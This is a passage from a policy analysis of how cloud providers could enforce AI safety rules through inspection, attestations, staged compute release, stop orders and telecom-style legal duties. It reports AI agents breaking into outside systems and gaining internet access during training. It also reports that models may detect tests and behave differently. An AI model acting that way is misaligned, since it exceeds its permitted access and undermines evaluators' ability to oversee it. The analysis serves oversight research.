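Safety checks differ from a social media company's commercial use of messages. Still, if the California ruling stands, a provider that gave itself a broad right to read its customers' files might strip those files of the Act's protection. People suing a developer could then try to get the files from the provider. Leaving inspection to an independent assessor would reduce this risk.

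A negotiated clause would also be better evidence of consent than the consumer terms in most of the cases Lu cites. Many people accept those terms without reading them, but OpenAI's lawyers presumably read its cloud contracts. However, a developer with several possible providers could refuse the clause, and a provider that wanted its business might give in. If a law required every provider to include the clause, the developer could no longer avoid it by going elsewhere, but its consent would mean less. A court might then treat an inspection as a government search and ask whether it was reasonable.

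### Whether usage data would be enough

Advocates of compute oversight answer most of these legal objections well by arguing that providers rarely need to see content. Heim and colleagues rely mainly on non-confidential data that providers already hold, and a provider checking a licence only needs to see the licence.

This reply is right for the duties in most current proposals. It removes most of the Fourth Amendment problem and all of the decryption problem, but disclosure would still require consent or a new statute, because the Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers may tell the government about usage.

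Usage data are not enough when a rule depends on what the customer is doing with the compute, such as whether it is running a required safety test. Microsoft had the same difficulty, because storage bills could support the allegation of mass surveillance but not show what was in the recordings. Lu accepts a trade-off, since the measurements that raise the fewest privacy concerns are not necessarily the ones most closely related to risk.

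A regulator can avoid many of these limits by using the provider's records only to decide whom to question. If the records show an undeclared training run, the regulator can demand an explanation from the developer, and a statute could make refusal a ground for suspending the run. If the developer uses a false name or ignores the demand, the government would probably want a warrant anyway. If the law made undeclared runs an offence, one on thousands of chips would be good evidence for a warrant.

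## Attestations before a large training run

A provider that is not allowed to read a customer's files can still ask the customer for attestations as evidence. These are statements, signed by the customer or an outside assessor, that the customer has met a stated requirement. The customer's consent removes most of the privacy problems, but an attestation can be wrong.

### Seven attestations

A provider could ask for seven attestations, listed here from the easiest to check to the hardest.

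| Attestation | Who signs | What backs it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity and purpose | A company officer | Company registers, ownership documents | A shell company hides the owner, or the purpose changes later |
| Planned compute | A company officer | The chips and hours reserved | Part of the run takes place at another provider |
| Notice to a government | The government office, by issuing a receipt | The receipt, which the office can confirm | The receipt is genuine but covers a smaller run |
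| Published safety framework | The developer's chief executive | The document itself | The developer does not follow it, or rewrites it |
| Security assessment | An outside security firm | System records, interviews, attempted break-ins | The assessment leaves out the training cluster or is out of date |
| Independent audit | An audit firm | Internal records, staff interviews | The auditor sees only what the developer selects |
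| Evaluation results | The testers | Test logs and access to the model | The testers had a different model, or failed to bring out its abilities |

A provider could check the first three in a few days, mostly against public registers and its own records. These attestations would establish who is training a model and how large it will be, but not how dangerous it will be.

Several laws now require developers to publish a safety framework, but developers can change its contents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. A provider that checked only whether a framework existed would have missed the change.

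An attestation can also be false when nobody has lied. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. An officer who attested in July that there had been only three incidents would have signed a false statement in good faith.

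### Standards an assessor could apply

The usual reference for assessing the security of model weights is a five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
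| 3 | A criminal gang or a hostile insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought no company could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies. It wrote the levels as goals, not as a certification scheme, so the reliability of a developer's claim to have reached level 3 depends on who checked it.

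Ordinary business certificates have established auditors. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single day, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months. The company chooses which systems the report covers, so a provider would have to confirm that they include the ones used for training. ISO 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and lines of responsibility, but a certified company can still train a dangerous model.

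The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what a provider would want. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to write a safety framework, protect their weights against insiders and non-state attackers (roughly RAND's third level), and report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. They must also let outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions.

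The FRONTIER Act, still in committee in the House, would create two kinds of outside check. The bill applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a provider's compute records would matter to it as well as the developer's accounts. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duties then depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years:

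- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, must hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own framework.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, distinguishes compliance from adequacy. Compliance is much easier to audit. To judge adequacy, the verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can reliably measure either. The verifier may see unredacted records at any time and must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

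Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the developer pays them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a good remedy for verifiers, who would lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. For the annual audit, the bill relies instead on banning financial interests between auditor and developer, though the developer may still pay the auditor's fee.

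But the audit could arrive too late for a compute provider. A company has 90 days to get one after it first qualifies as a large developer, and it may not qualify until it starts its first frontier training run. A 90-day run could be finished by the time the audit is due.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another source of certificates in July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that a model would later have to pass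 before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

The body's independence would need protection, because the leading AI companies would fund it (Fortune, 2026) and the private sector would supply most of its hardware and technical staff (SiliconANGLE). Hassabis wants independent experts on the board, which would help. A provider could use the body's verdict to decide whether to run a finished model for the public. The verdict would be less useful before training, although Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks.

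### What METR needed to review Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

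Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

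A cloud company could read this review as a pass or a fail. A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would leave out the reason, which matters here. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, that is poor evidence that the next one will be safe, since the developer is training it to be more capable.

An earlier METR review was similarly mixed. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. No assessor would have such evidence before a training run.

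A third project shows what deeper access involves. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. A provider that waited eleven weeks for a similar estimate would be waiting for most of a 90-day training run.

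Outsiders can check little of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions may well be justified, but they leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

Access to private documents can also change how a provider interprets a public statement. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public statement was defensible, but a provider that read only that statement would not have known how close the estimate was to two, or that a higher figure was plausible.

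Assessors' access is improving. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. Such access makes the assessor worth attacking too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, thieves took a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data.

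### Testing a model before it exists

An assessor cannot test a model for dangerous abilities before training starts, so the best available substitutes are the developer's plans and the test results of its previous model. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger run will improve a model's average accuracy, but not when a particular ability will appear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in ability with scale among the limits of its analysis.

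Providers could partly solve this by releasing compute in stages. Developers already save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. An assessor could test some of these checkpoints, and the provider could release the next block of compute only if the results are satisfactory. The EU code already asks developers to run lighter tests at points that they may define by training compute.

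Suppose the customer is the one from the earlier worked example, which trains on 100,000 H100s for 90 days and uses 3.1 × 10^26 operations in all. Each test takes two weeks, and no result permits training beyond twice the compute of the copy tested. The process would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer supplies its documents and the results for its previous model. On that basis, the assessor certifies the first 34 days.
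2. On an agreed day, the developer saves a copy and gives the assessor access to it. Training continues.
3. The assessor tests the copy for dangers that all sides agreed on in advance.
4. If the copy passes, the assessor signs a certificate naming the developer, the training run and a new compute limit.
5. The provider checks the signature and raises the limit. If no certificate arrives, the job stops at the old one.

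Four tests would cover the run:

| Copy saved | Operations so far | Result due | Training permitted until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | 6.9 × 10^25 | Day 34 | Day 40 |
| Day 26 | 9.0 × 10^25 | Day 40 | Day 52 |
| Day 38 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Day 52 | Day 76 |
| Day 62 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Day 76 | Day 90, the end of the run |

The tests bunch together early in the run because the total doubles fastest then. If each took one week instead of two, three tests would be enough. Training has to continue during the tests because idle chips are expensive. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so stopping it for four two-week tests would add about $270 million to a $432 million run.

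The factor of two is a guess. A smaller factor would be safer but would need more tests, and nobody knows what factor would be small enough. Compute is also an imperfect trigger for testing, because a change of method, such as starting reinforcement learning, can improve a model considerably with relatively little compute. The schedule should therefore include a test whenever a new stage of training begins and another on the finished model.

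Half-trained models can look less dangerous than they are because they have not yet had the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. The assessor would need to give each copy a short version of that training before testing it, which takes expertise and some of the two weeks. More advanced models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and Anthropic's risk report says this may happen more often than the company believes.

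Sometimes a test gives no clear answer. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that in June 2026 METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own. The parties would have to agree beforehand what happens after an unclear result. Letting training continue would give developers a reason to make their models hard to test, but stopping it could cost a developer millions of dollars a day for the assessor's failure. A short extension with a fixed limit seems the most reasonable compromise.

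Harm can also occur before the first checkpoint. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reconstructs the events that led to OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI began training a model on 7 May. The next day an agent attacked one of the company's own servers to get internet access, and by 26 May, day 20 of the run, agents had gained it. In the schedule above, the first test result would arrive on day 34. Staged release therefore needs to be combined with continuous monitoring by the developer.

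### Judging the evidence or checking the certificate

A cloud provider should not try to judge the substance of this evidence. METR employs specialists in the subject and had far more access than a provider would get, but its conclusions were still very uncertain. Also, if each provider applied its own standard, a developer could choose the least demanding provider.

The provider should contact the issuer to confirm that the certificate is genuine and still valid, and that it names this developer and this training run. With the customer's advance consent, it should also tell the assessor and the regulator if the reserved chips could deliver more compute than the certificate allows.

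This arrangement depends on someone deciding whose certificates count. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Until such a law passes, a provider that demanded an assessment would have to choose acceptable assessors itself, and would thereby indirectly judge the substance.

### Who checks the provider

A developer's security assessment is incomplete unless it covers the cloud provider, because the weights are on the provider's machines. Cloud companies usually hire their own auditors to produce SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported in 2025 that the weakest companies in the ranking did not even have SOC 2 or ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security.

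SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has since tested these companies directly, examining 32 clusters from 25 providers from April to July 2026. Most of the findings that Nanos and colleagues published in August concern "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from them.

The testers looked only for publicly known flaws, some of them more than three years old. At several providers, they could see information about other customers. At one, a badly configured monitoring system gave them access to activity records for every customer, including banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. At another, where much of the software was over two years out of date, they took an afternoon to build an attack that let one customer run programs on another's machines. They tried it only between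 two of their own accounts.

The testers reported the problems privately before publication, and every affected provider either confirmed a fix or had one that SemiAnalysis could verify. The provider with the intelligence agency's data fixed its flaw within a week, but the one with the old software needed several months and repeated reminders. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword an earlier finding.

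These results are better evidence about small providers than about hyperscalers, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its rankings. But an official assessor could copy its method by renting two accounts and trying to get from one into the other. The assessor would have to repeat the test often, since new flaws appear every month, and name the particular cluster on the certificate. SemiAnalysis found that even Microsoft's Azure, which met some of its minimum software versions, had a chip driver below the minimum.

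Fixing security flaws across the whole industry is a larger problem. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) says the existing system for finding, disclosing and repairing cloud vulnerabilities is inadequate for AI.

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers already rent bare metal and generally let the provider's staff view their systems but not change them. Renting bare metal protects developers from many of the flaws SemiAnalysis found, which arise when customers share machines, but not from flaws in shared networks. An assessor independent of both the developer and the provider should therefore test the cluster, including its network, before the weights arrive.

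## Telephone carriers and internet providers as a precedent

A compute provider that finds a customer's certificate missing or out of date needs to know what it is legally required to do. Telephone companies have dealt with similar questions for decades. In the United States, they must serve customers on fair terms, help the government carry out lawful wiretaps, and block calls from companies that regulators have removed from a list. Separate rules determine when a carrier or internet company is liable for harm its users cause.

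### The duty to serve

A common carrier is a business that must serve any customer who asks and pays. English judges developed the idea for trades such as ferries, and Congress applied it to telephone companies in the Communications Act of 1934. A carrier must provide service on reasonable request, charge just and reasonable prices, and not discriminate unreasonably between customers.

If compute providers were common carriers, they would largely lose the discretion to decide who can use their services. Amazon, for example, could not turn a developer away because it distrusted the developer's attitude to safety.

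Hyperscalers are almost certainly not common carriers. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone network, decided that services that process customers' data, rather than just transmitting it, fell outside common carriage. Companies were already renting out time on remote computers then, so the ruling covered the cloud's direct predecessors. Congress made a similar distinction in 1996 between telecommunications and "information services", which store or process information. In January 2025 a federal appeals court put even ordinary internet access in the second category, and renting out AI chips fits there more clearly. Hyperscalers' contracts also weigh against treating them as common carriers. Under a 1976 appeals court decision, a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal and on what terms, which is how hyperscalers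 deal with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Congress could impose a duty to serve by statute without giving up safety enforcement, because common carriage has never protected unlawful use. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a law enforcement agency can notify a carrier in writing that someone is using a line for illegal gambling. The carrier must then warn the subscriber and cut off the line, but it doesn't have to decide for itself whether the use is illegal. It owes no damages for complying, and the subscriber can ask a court to restore the service.

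### The duty to assist

By the early 1990s digital switches and mobile phones were making wiretaps harder. Congress responded with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, known as CALEA. It requires carriers to design their networks so that, when they receive a court order or other lawful authorisation, they can:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them;
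- supply whatever data they reasonably have on who called whom;
- deliver both to the government in a usable form;
- do all this without alerting the subscriber or exposing other people's calls.

The authority to wiretap comes from statutes other than CALEA, usually through a judge. CALEA bars the government from dictating the design of a carrier's equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. An employee of the carrier must take part in switching on each interception, so police cannot do it remotely on their own. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment.

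Under the Act, a carrier must decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. When customers hold their own keys, the carrier meets its obligation by handing over the encrypted data.

CALEA exempts information services, so it does not cover cloud computing, although the FCC extended it in 2005 to broadband access and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A similar law for compute would mainly aim to stop workloads. It might require a provider to be able to find all the machines serving a named customer, preserve the records, and halt the jobs within a set number of hours. Encryption would do little to prevent this, because a provider can switch off a machine without reading its contents.

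California's SB 1047 would have required an off switch without specifying who could order an operator to use it. CALEA did not need to specify who could order a wiretap because existing wiretap law already did. No American statute yet establishes a procedure for ordering a provider to stop an unsafe training run, so a compute law would have to create one.

Isolating the target of an order would be the difficult part. A carrier can tap one phone number without affecting others, but a cloud company can usually act only against a whole account. The legislature might therefore have to require large developers to keep an up-to-date record of which machines run which model, and to give the provider access to it when an order arrives.

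Attackers would also target any such mechanism. In 2024 American officials found that hackers working for China had broken into several carriers and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests. An attacker who gained control of a shutdown system could turn off a service with millions of users. That risk alone would justify copying CALEA's requirement that a human employee be involved.

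A carrier also loses very little business from a wiretap, since the subscriber does not know about it and keeps paying. A compute provider that obeys a stop order loses revenue every day, and its customer may sue. The provider would need the kind of immunity the Wire Act gives carriers.

### The duty to block

Illegal automated calls, or robocalls, usually pass through several companies. The caller's phone company, called the originating provider, hands the call to one or more intermediate providers, which pass it to the recipient's phone company. Many originating providers are small internet phone companies that are cheap to set up, and some exist mainly to carry illegal calls.

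A 2019 law, the TRACED Act, required providers to adopt a system in which digital signatures vouch for the caller's number. In 2021 the FCC opened a public database in which providers describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) sets out how the present rules fit together:

1. Every voice provider must file in the database. A filing includes business details and a plan for preventing illegal calls.
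2. An originating provider must know its customers and take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop them making illegal calls.
3. Every provider must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies handing it calls are not sending large volumes of illegal ones.
4. A provider may accept calls directly from another only if the other company is in the database and the FCC has not removed it.

Every other provider has to refuse calls from a company that has been removed from the database, which shuts the company out of the American phone network. It needs the consent of two FCC bureaus before it can file again. Carriers only have to look the company up, not judge whether it deserved to be removed.

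The Robocall Mitigation Database holds more than 11,000 filings, and the FCC removed over 1,400 between January 2025 and July 2026. Most were removed in August 2025, in two batches of 185 and 1,203 providers. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*, a legal briefing on the larger batch, reports that other carriers had two days from the order, until 27 August, to stop accepting the removed companies' traffic. The FCC removed another 14 in September 2026.

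Many of the removed companies barely contested their removal. One, Belthrough, answered neither the FCC's first notice nor the order that followed. Another had used the personal details of someone unconnected to the company in its filing. A frontier developer facing removal from a similar list would respond quickly and with skilled lawyers, so the speed of these cases is a poor guide to how long a contested one would take.

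The effect on illegal calls is harder to establish. The FCC describes its actions as effective at removing bad actors' filings, but that is much easier than reducing calls. The best result came from a narrower order in July 2022, which told carriers to stop carrying traffic from a group of companies behind billions of calls selling car warranties. The FCC later reported that those calls had fallen by 99%. Total robocalls fell much less. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, though those totals include legal calls, such as appointment reminders, and predate the mass removals of 2025. Still, blocking seems to work very well against an operation that the regulator has identified and much less well against illegal robocalls overall, because other callers replace the ones that are blocked.

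Some of them are probably the same people under new names. The FCC suspects that removed companies keep "dummy" filings in reserve, registered to businesses that don't exist, so they can restart quickly. The standard fines are also small, at $10,000 for false information and $1,000 for a late update, although a violation continues until the company corrects it. In July 2026 the FCC asked whether new entrants should have to provide a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, so that there would be money to collect if a court later enforced a fine.

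The FCC is also replacing general duties with specific ones. DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive "know your customer" obligations for originating providers* (2026) describes an April proposal to make originating providers collect and verify specified information before activating a customer's service, check it again if red flags appear, and keep it for four years after the customer leaves. A May proposal would require every provider to vet and monitor the companies that send it calls, and to cut off any likely to be a source of illegal calls. A compute law could use the same rule for resellers.

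The FCC has already adopted new rules on phone numbers. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, internet phone companies will have to make new national security certifications to get or keep direct access to American numbers. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, reports that the FCC voted in November to deny such access to China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. A system built to stop nuisance calls has become a tool of foreign policy within a few years, as the banking rules did, so developers have reason to expect the same of a compute list.

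### When a company is liable for its users

A legislature can also influence an intermediary indirectly, by making it pay for its users' wrongdoing unless it takes certain precautions. Congress did this for online copyright in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which gives internet companies a safe harbour from damages over their users' infringement if they meet its conditions. One condition is a policy, reasonably implemented, of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Companies that host files must also take down infringing material when a copyright owner reports it, but no company has to search for infringement to qualify.

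Cox Communications, an American internet provider, did little to stop its subscribers from infringing copyright. Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers who were sharing music. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests. In two years it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. In an earlier case, an appeals court held in 2018 that Cox had lost the safe harbour, and a jury later awarded Sony and other labels $1 billion.

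The Supreme Court overturned Cox's liability 9–0 on 25 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement is not enough. Cox's loss of the safe harbour did not change the outcome, because failing to meet the safe harbour's conditions does not itself create liability (Cooley, *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*, 2026).

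Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. They would have kept the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting, and warned that the ruling left internet providers with no realistic reason to act against infringers. They ruled for Cox because it did not know who was infringing, since a notice identified a household's or university's connection but not a person.

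Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, whereas an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can cut them off when it learns of a violation. The criticism is persuasive. For AI, the distinction would separate a chip vendor, which has usually already handed over its product, from a cloud company, which provides its service continuously.

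The Court had already taken a narrow view of aiding and abetting in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, decided unanimously on 18 May 2023. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The claim failed the test of "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The companies had treated the group like any of their billion other users. The reasoning matters beyond social media because plaintiffs have brought similar claims against banks, energy companies and drug makers (Mayer Brown, 2023).

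### A customer that skips a required evaluation

Suppose a law requires developers to have each new model tested for dangerous abilities before release. A developer skips the test and tells its cloud provider, which keeps supplying chips. The released model then helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, and the patients sue the provider.

The patients would probably lose. *Cox* is a copyright case and would not bind a court here, but its reasoning favours the provider, because the provider neither encouraged the violation nor sold a service useful only for violations. A cluster built to one developer's order is tailored to that developer, not to violations. Under *Taamneh*, the patients would have to show that the provider culpably participated in the wrong that injured them. The provider knew about a missed test but not about the attack, and a missed test does not make an attack likely.

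The provider's position is still weaker than Twitter's or Cox's. It knows which customer broke the law, it has a handful of customers of this size rather than a billion, and its engineers may work with the developer every day. It also profits more directly. Copyright law has a separate doctrine, vicarious liability, for companies that can control an infringer and benefit financially from the infringement itself. The appeals court cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. A compute provider that charges by the chip-hour would find that defence harder to use. The doctrine does not apply to AI safety rules, but a legislature that wanted to make providers liable could adopt the same test.

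The provider's liability also depends on how the law words the developer's duty. If the law requires a test before release, chips supplied during training are only remotely connected to the violation. But if it forbids training past a certain point without a test, every further hour of compute helps the developer break the law, and the provider knows it. The two concurring justices in *Cox* would infer intent where a company knows that the wrongful result is substantially certain. But that is a minority view, and the patients would still have to link the unlawful training to the attack.

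A law requiring the provider to cut off the customer would remove nearly all of this uncertainty. The Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh* notes that Justice Thomas thought the family might have had a stronger case if some independent duty had required the companies to remove the content or drop the customers. The main American AI laws contain no such duty, so a provider that learns that a customer skipped an evaluation can act if its contract allows it, or do nothing at little legal risk.

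A safe harbour alone would change little, because it protects a company only from liability that already exists. Congress would first have to make providers liable for supplying a developer that was breaking safety law, and could then exempt those that had checked certificates and obeyed stop orders. The exemption should state exactly when a provider must act. The copyright safe harbour required internet providers to terminate repeat infringers only "in appropriate circumstances", which left Cox room to do almost nothing about them, even though it readily terminated customers who didn't pay.

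### Which duty suits compute

The duty to assist fits best. Phone companies need a standing list of companies to refuse because a call is over in minutes and no official could review each one. A large training run takes months, which leaves time for the government to make the decision and the provider only to carry it out. If a regulator learned of a violation on day 20 of a 90-day run and needed a week to get an order from a judge, it could still stop the run with 63 days to go. The provider would need the technical ability to stop a run, as under CALEA, and immunity for obeying, as under the Wire Act.

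Checking a list when a customer signs a contract would be a useful addition, because it would catch developers unknown to the regulator and cost almost nothing. A duty to serve matters mainly to smaller developers that a provider might refuse for no good reason, and it could wait until there was evidence of such refusals.

The telephone precedent is limited because AI developers depend less on their computing providers than phone companies depend on other carriers. A company that the FCC removes from its database cannot reach its victims without other carriers, so it goes out of business when they refuse its calls. A developer needs its provider only until training ends, after which it can run a copy of the model on far fewer chips, perhaps in another country. Developers that own their data centres, such as Google, have no outside cloud provider that could refuse them service.

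The other large difference is in the contracts. A robocaller pays little for its service and can lose it in two days without much consequence. A frontier developer may have reserved a cluster for years under a contract that commits the developer to minimum payments and the provider to uninterrupted service. A caller who is wrongly blocked can redial, whereas wrongly stopping a training run leaves chips idle at a cost of millions of dollars a day. The developer can resume from its last checkpoint, so a mistaken order would be expensive but not irreversible. If the provider has immunity, the government or the developer would have to pay for the mistake.

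## Refusing or withdrawing compute

Switching off a customer's machines is the most drastic response to a missing certificate or a broken rule. Heim and colleagues list milder ones, such as fining the customer, slowing its access, giving it fewer chips, or stopping only the workload of concern.

### From a warning to termination

Each measure affects a training run differently from a model that already serves the public.

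| Measure | Effect on a training run | Effect on a model in public use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None, unless the developer changes something | None |
| Hold on expansion | The current run continues, but a larger one has to wait | Users face limits if demand keeps growing |
| Throttling | The run takes longer | Answers slow down, or users get fewer of them |
| Suspension | The run stops, and can resume from its last checkpoint | The service fails unless other providers can take over |
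| Termination | The developer has to move the run elsewhere | The developer has to move the service elsewhere |

Throttling can cause long delays. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, suppose the provider took away half the chips on day 20. The remaining 70 days of work would take 140, and the run would end on day 160.

A hold on expansion could badly hurt a fast-growing developer. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth and saw 80-fold growth in early 2026. The resulting shortage of compute led to usage limits that frustrated customers. If a provider had refused to sell Anthropic more chips at that point, the limits would have tightened even with every existing machine still running. For a developer whose paperwork is late, a hold is probably the best first step, because it delays the next large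 training run without interrupting anyone's service.

Standard cloud contracts already allow the harsher measures. Amazon Web Services (AWS) may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's use endangers a third party's security or could expose someone to liability. It may terminate the contract if the customer doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, or for any reason with 30 days' notice. Google Cloud expects customers to fix violations at once, according to its *project suspension guidelines*. If a customer doesn't, Google may shut down the project's workloads, and the customer can appeal. Frontier developers negotiate their own terms, which may be quite different.

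Termination is harsher than suspension but gives the provider less leverage. After an ordinary termination, AWS lets a customer that has paid its bills retrieve its data for 30 days, so a developer could take its checkpoints to a less careful provider. A suspended developer has more reason to stay and fix the problem. Deleting the data would also be a mistake, because investigators might need the checkpoints and logs. AWS does not promise to keep data when it terminates an account for cause, and Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension, so a safety law should require providers to preserve this material.

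### SpaceX and Anthropic

In May 2026 SpaceX publicly attached a safety condition to the compute it supplies to Anthropic, a frontier developer. Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX later disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in May and June, for capacity there and at the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the announcement (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

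Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff to learn how they made sure its AI was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He then added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

It is doubtful whether any contract contains this term. Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it did not need to file the agreements, so outsiders could not check.

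Accounts of the lease's length also conflict:

| Account | Length | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing, 20 May | Payments until May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Musk's posts, late May | 180 days | 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's prospectus, 12 June | Payments until May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
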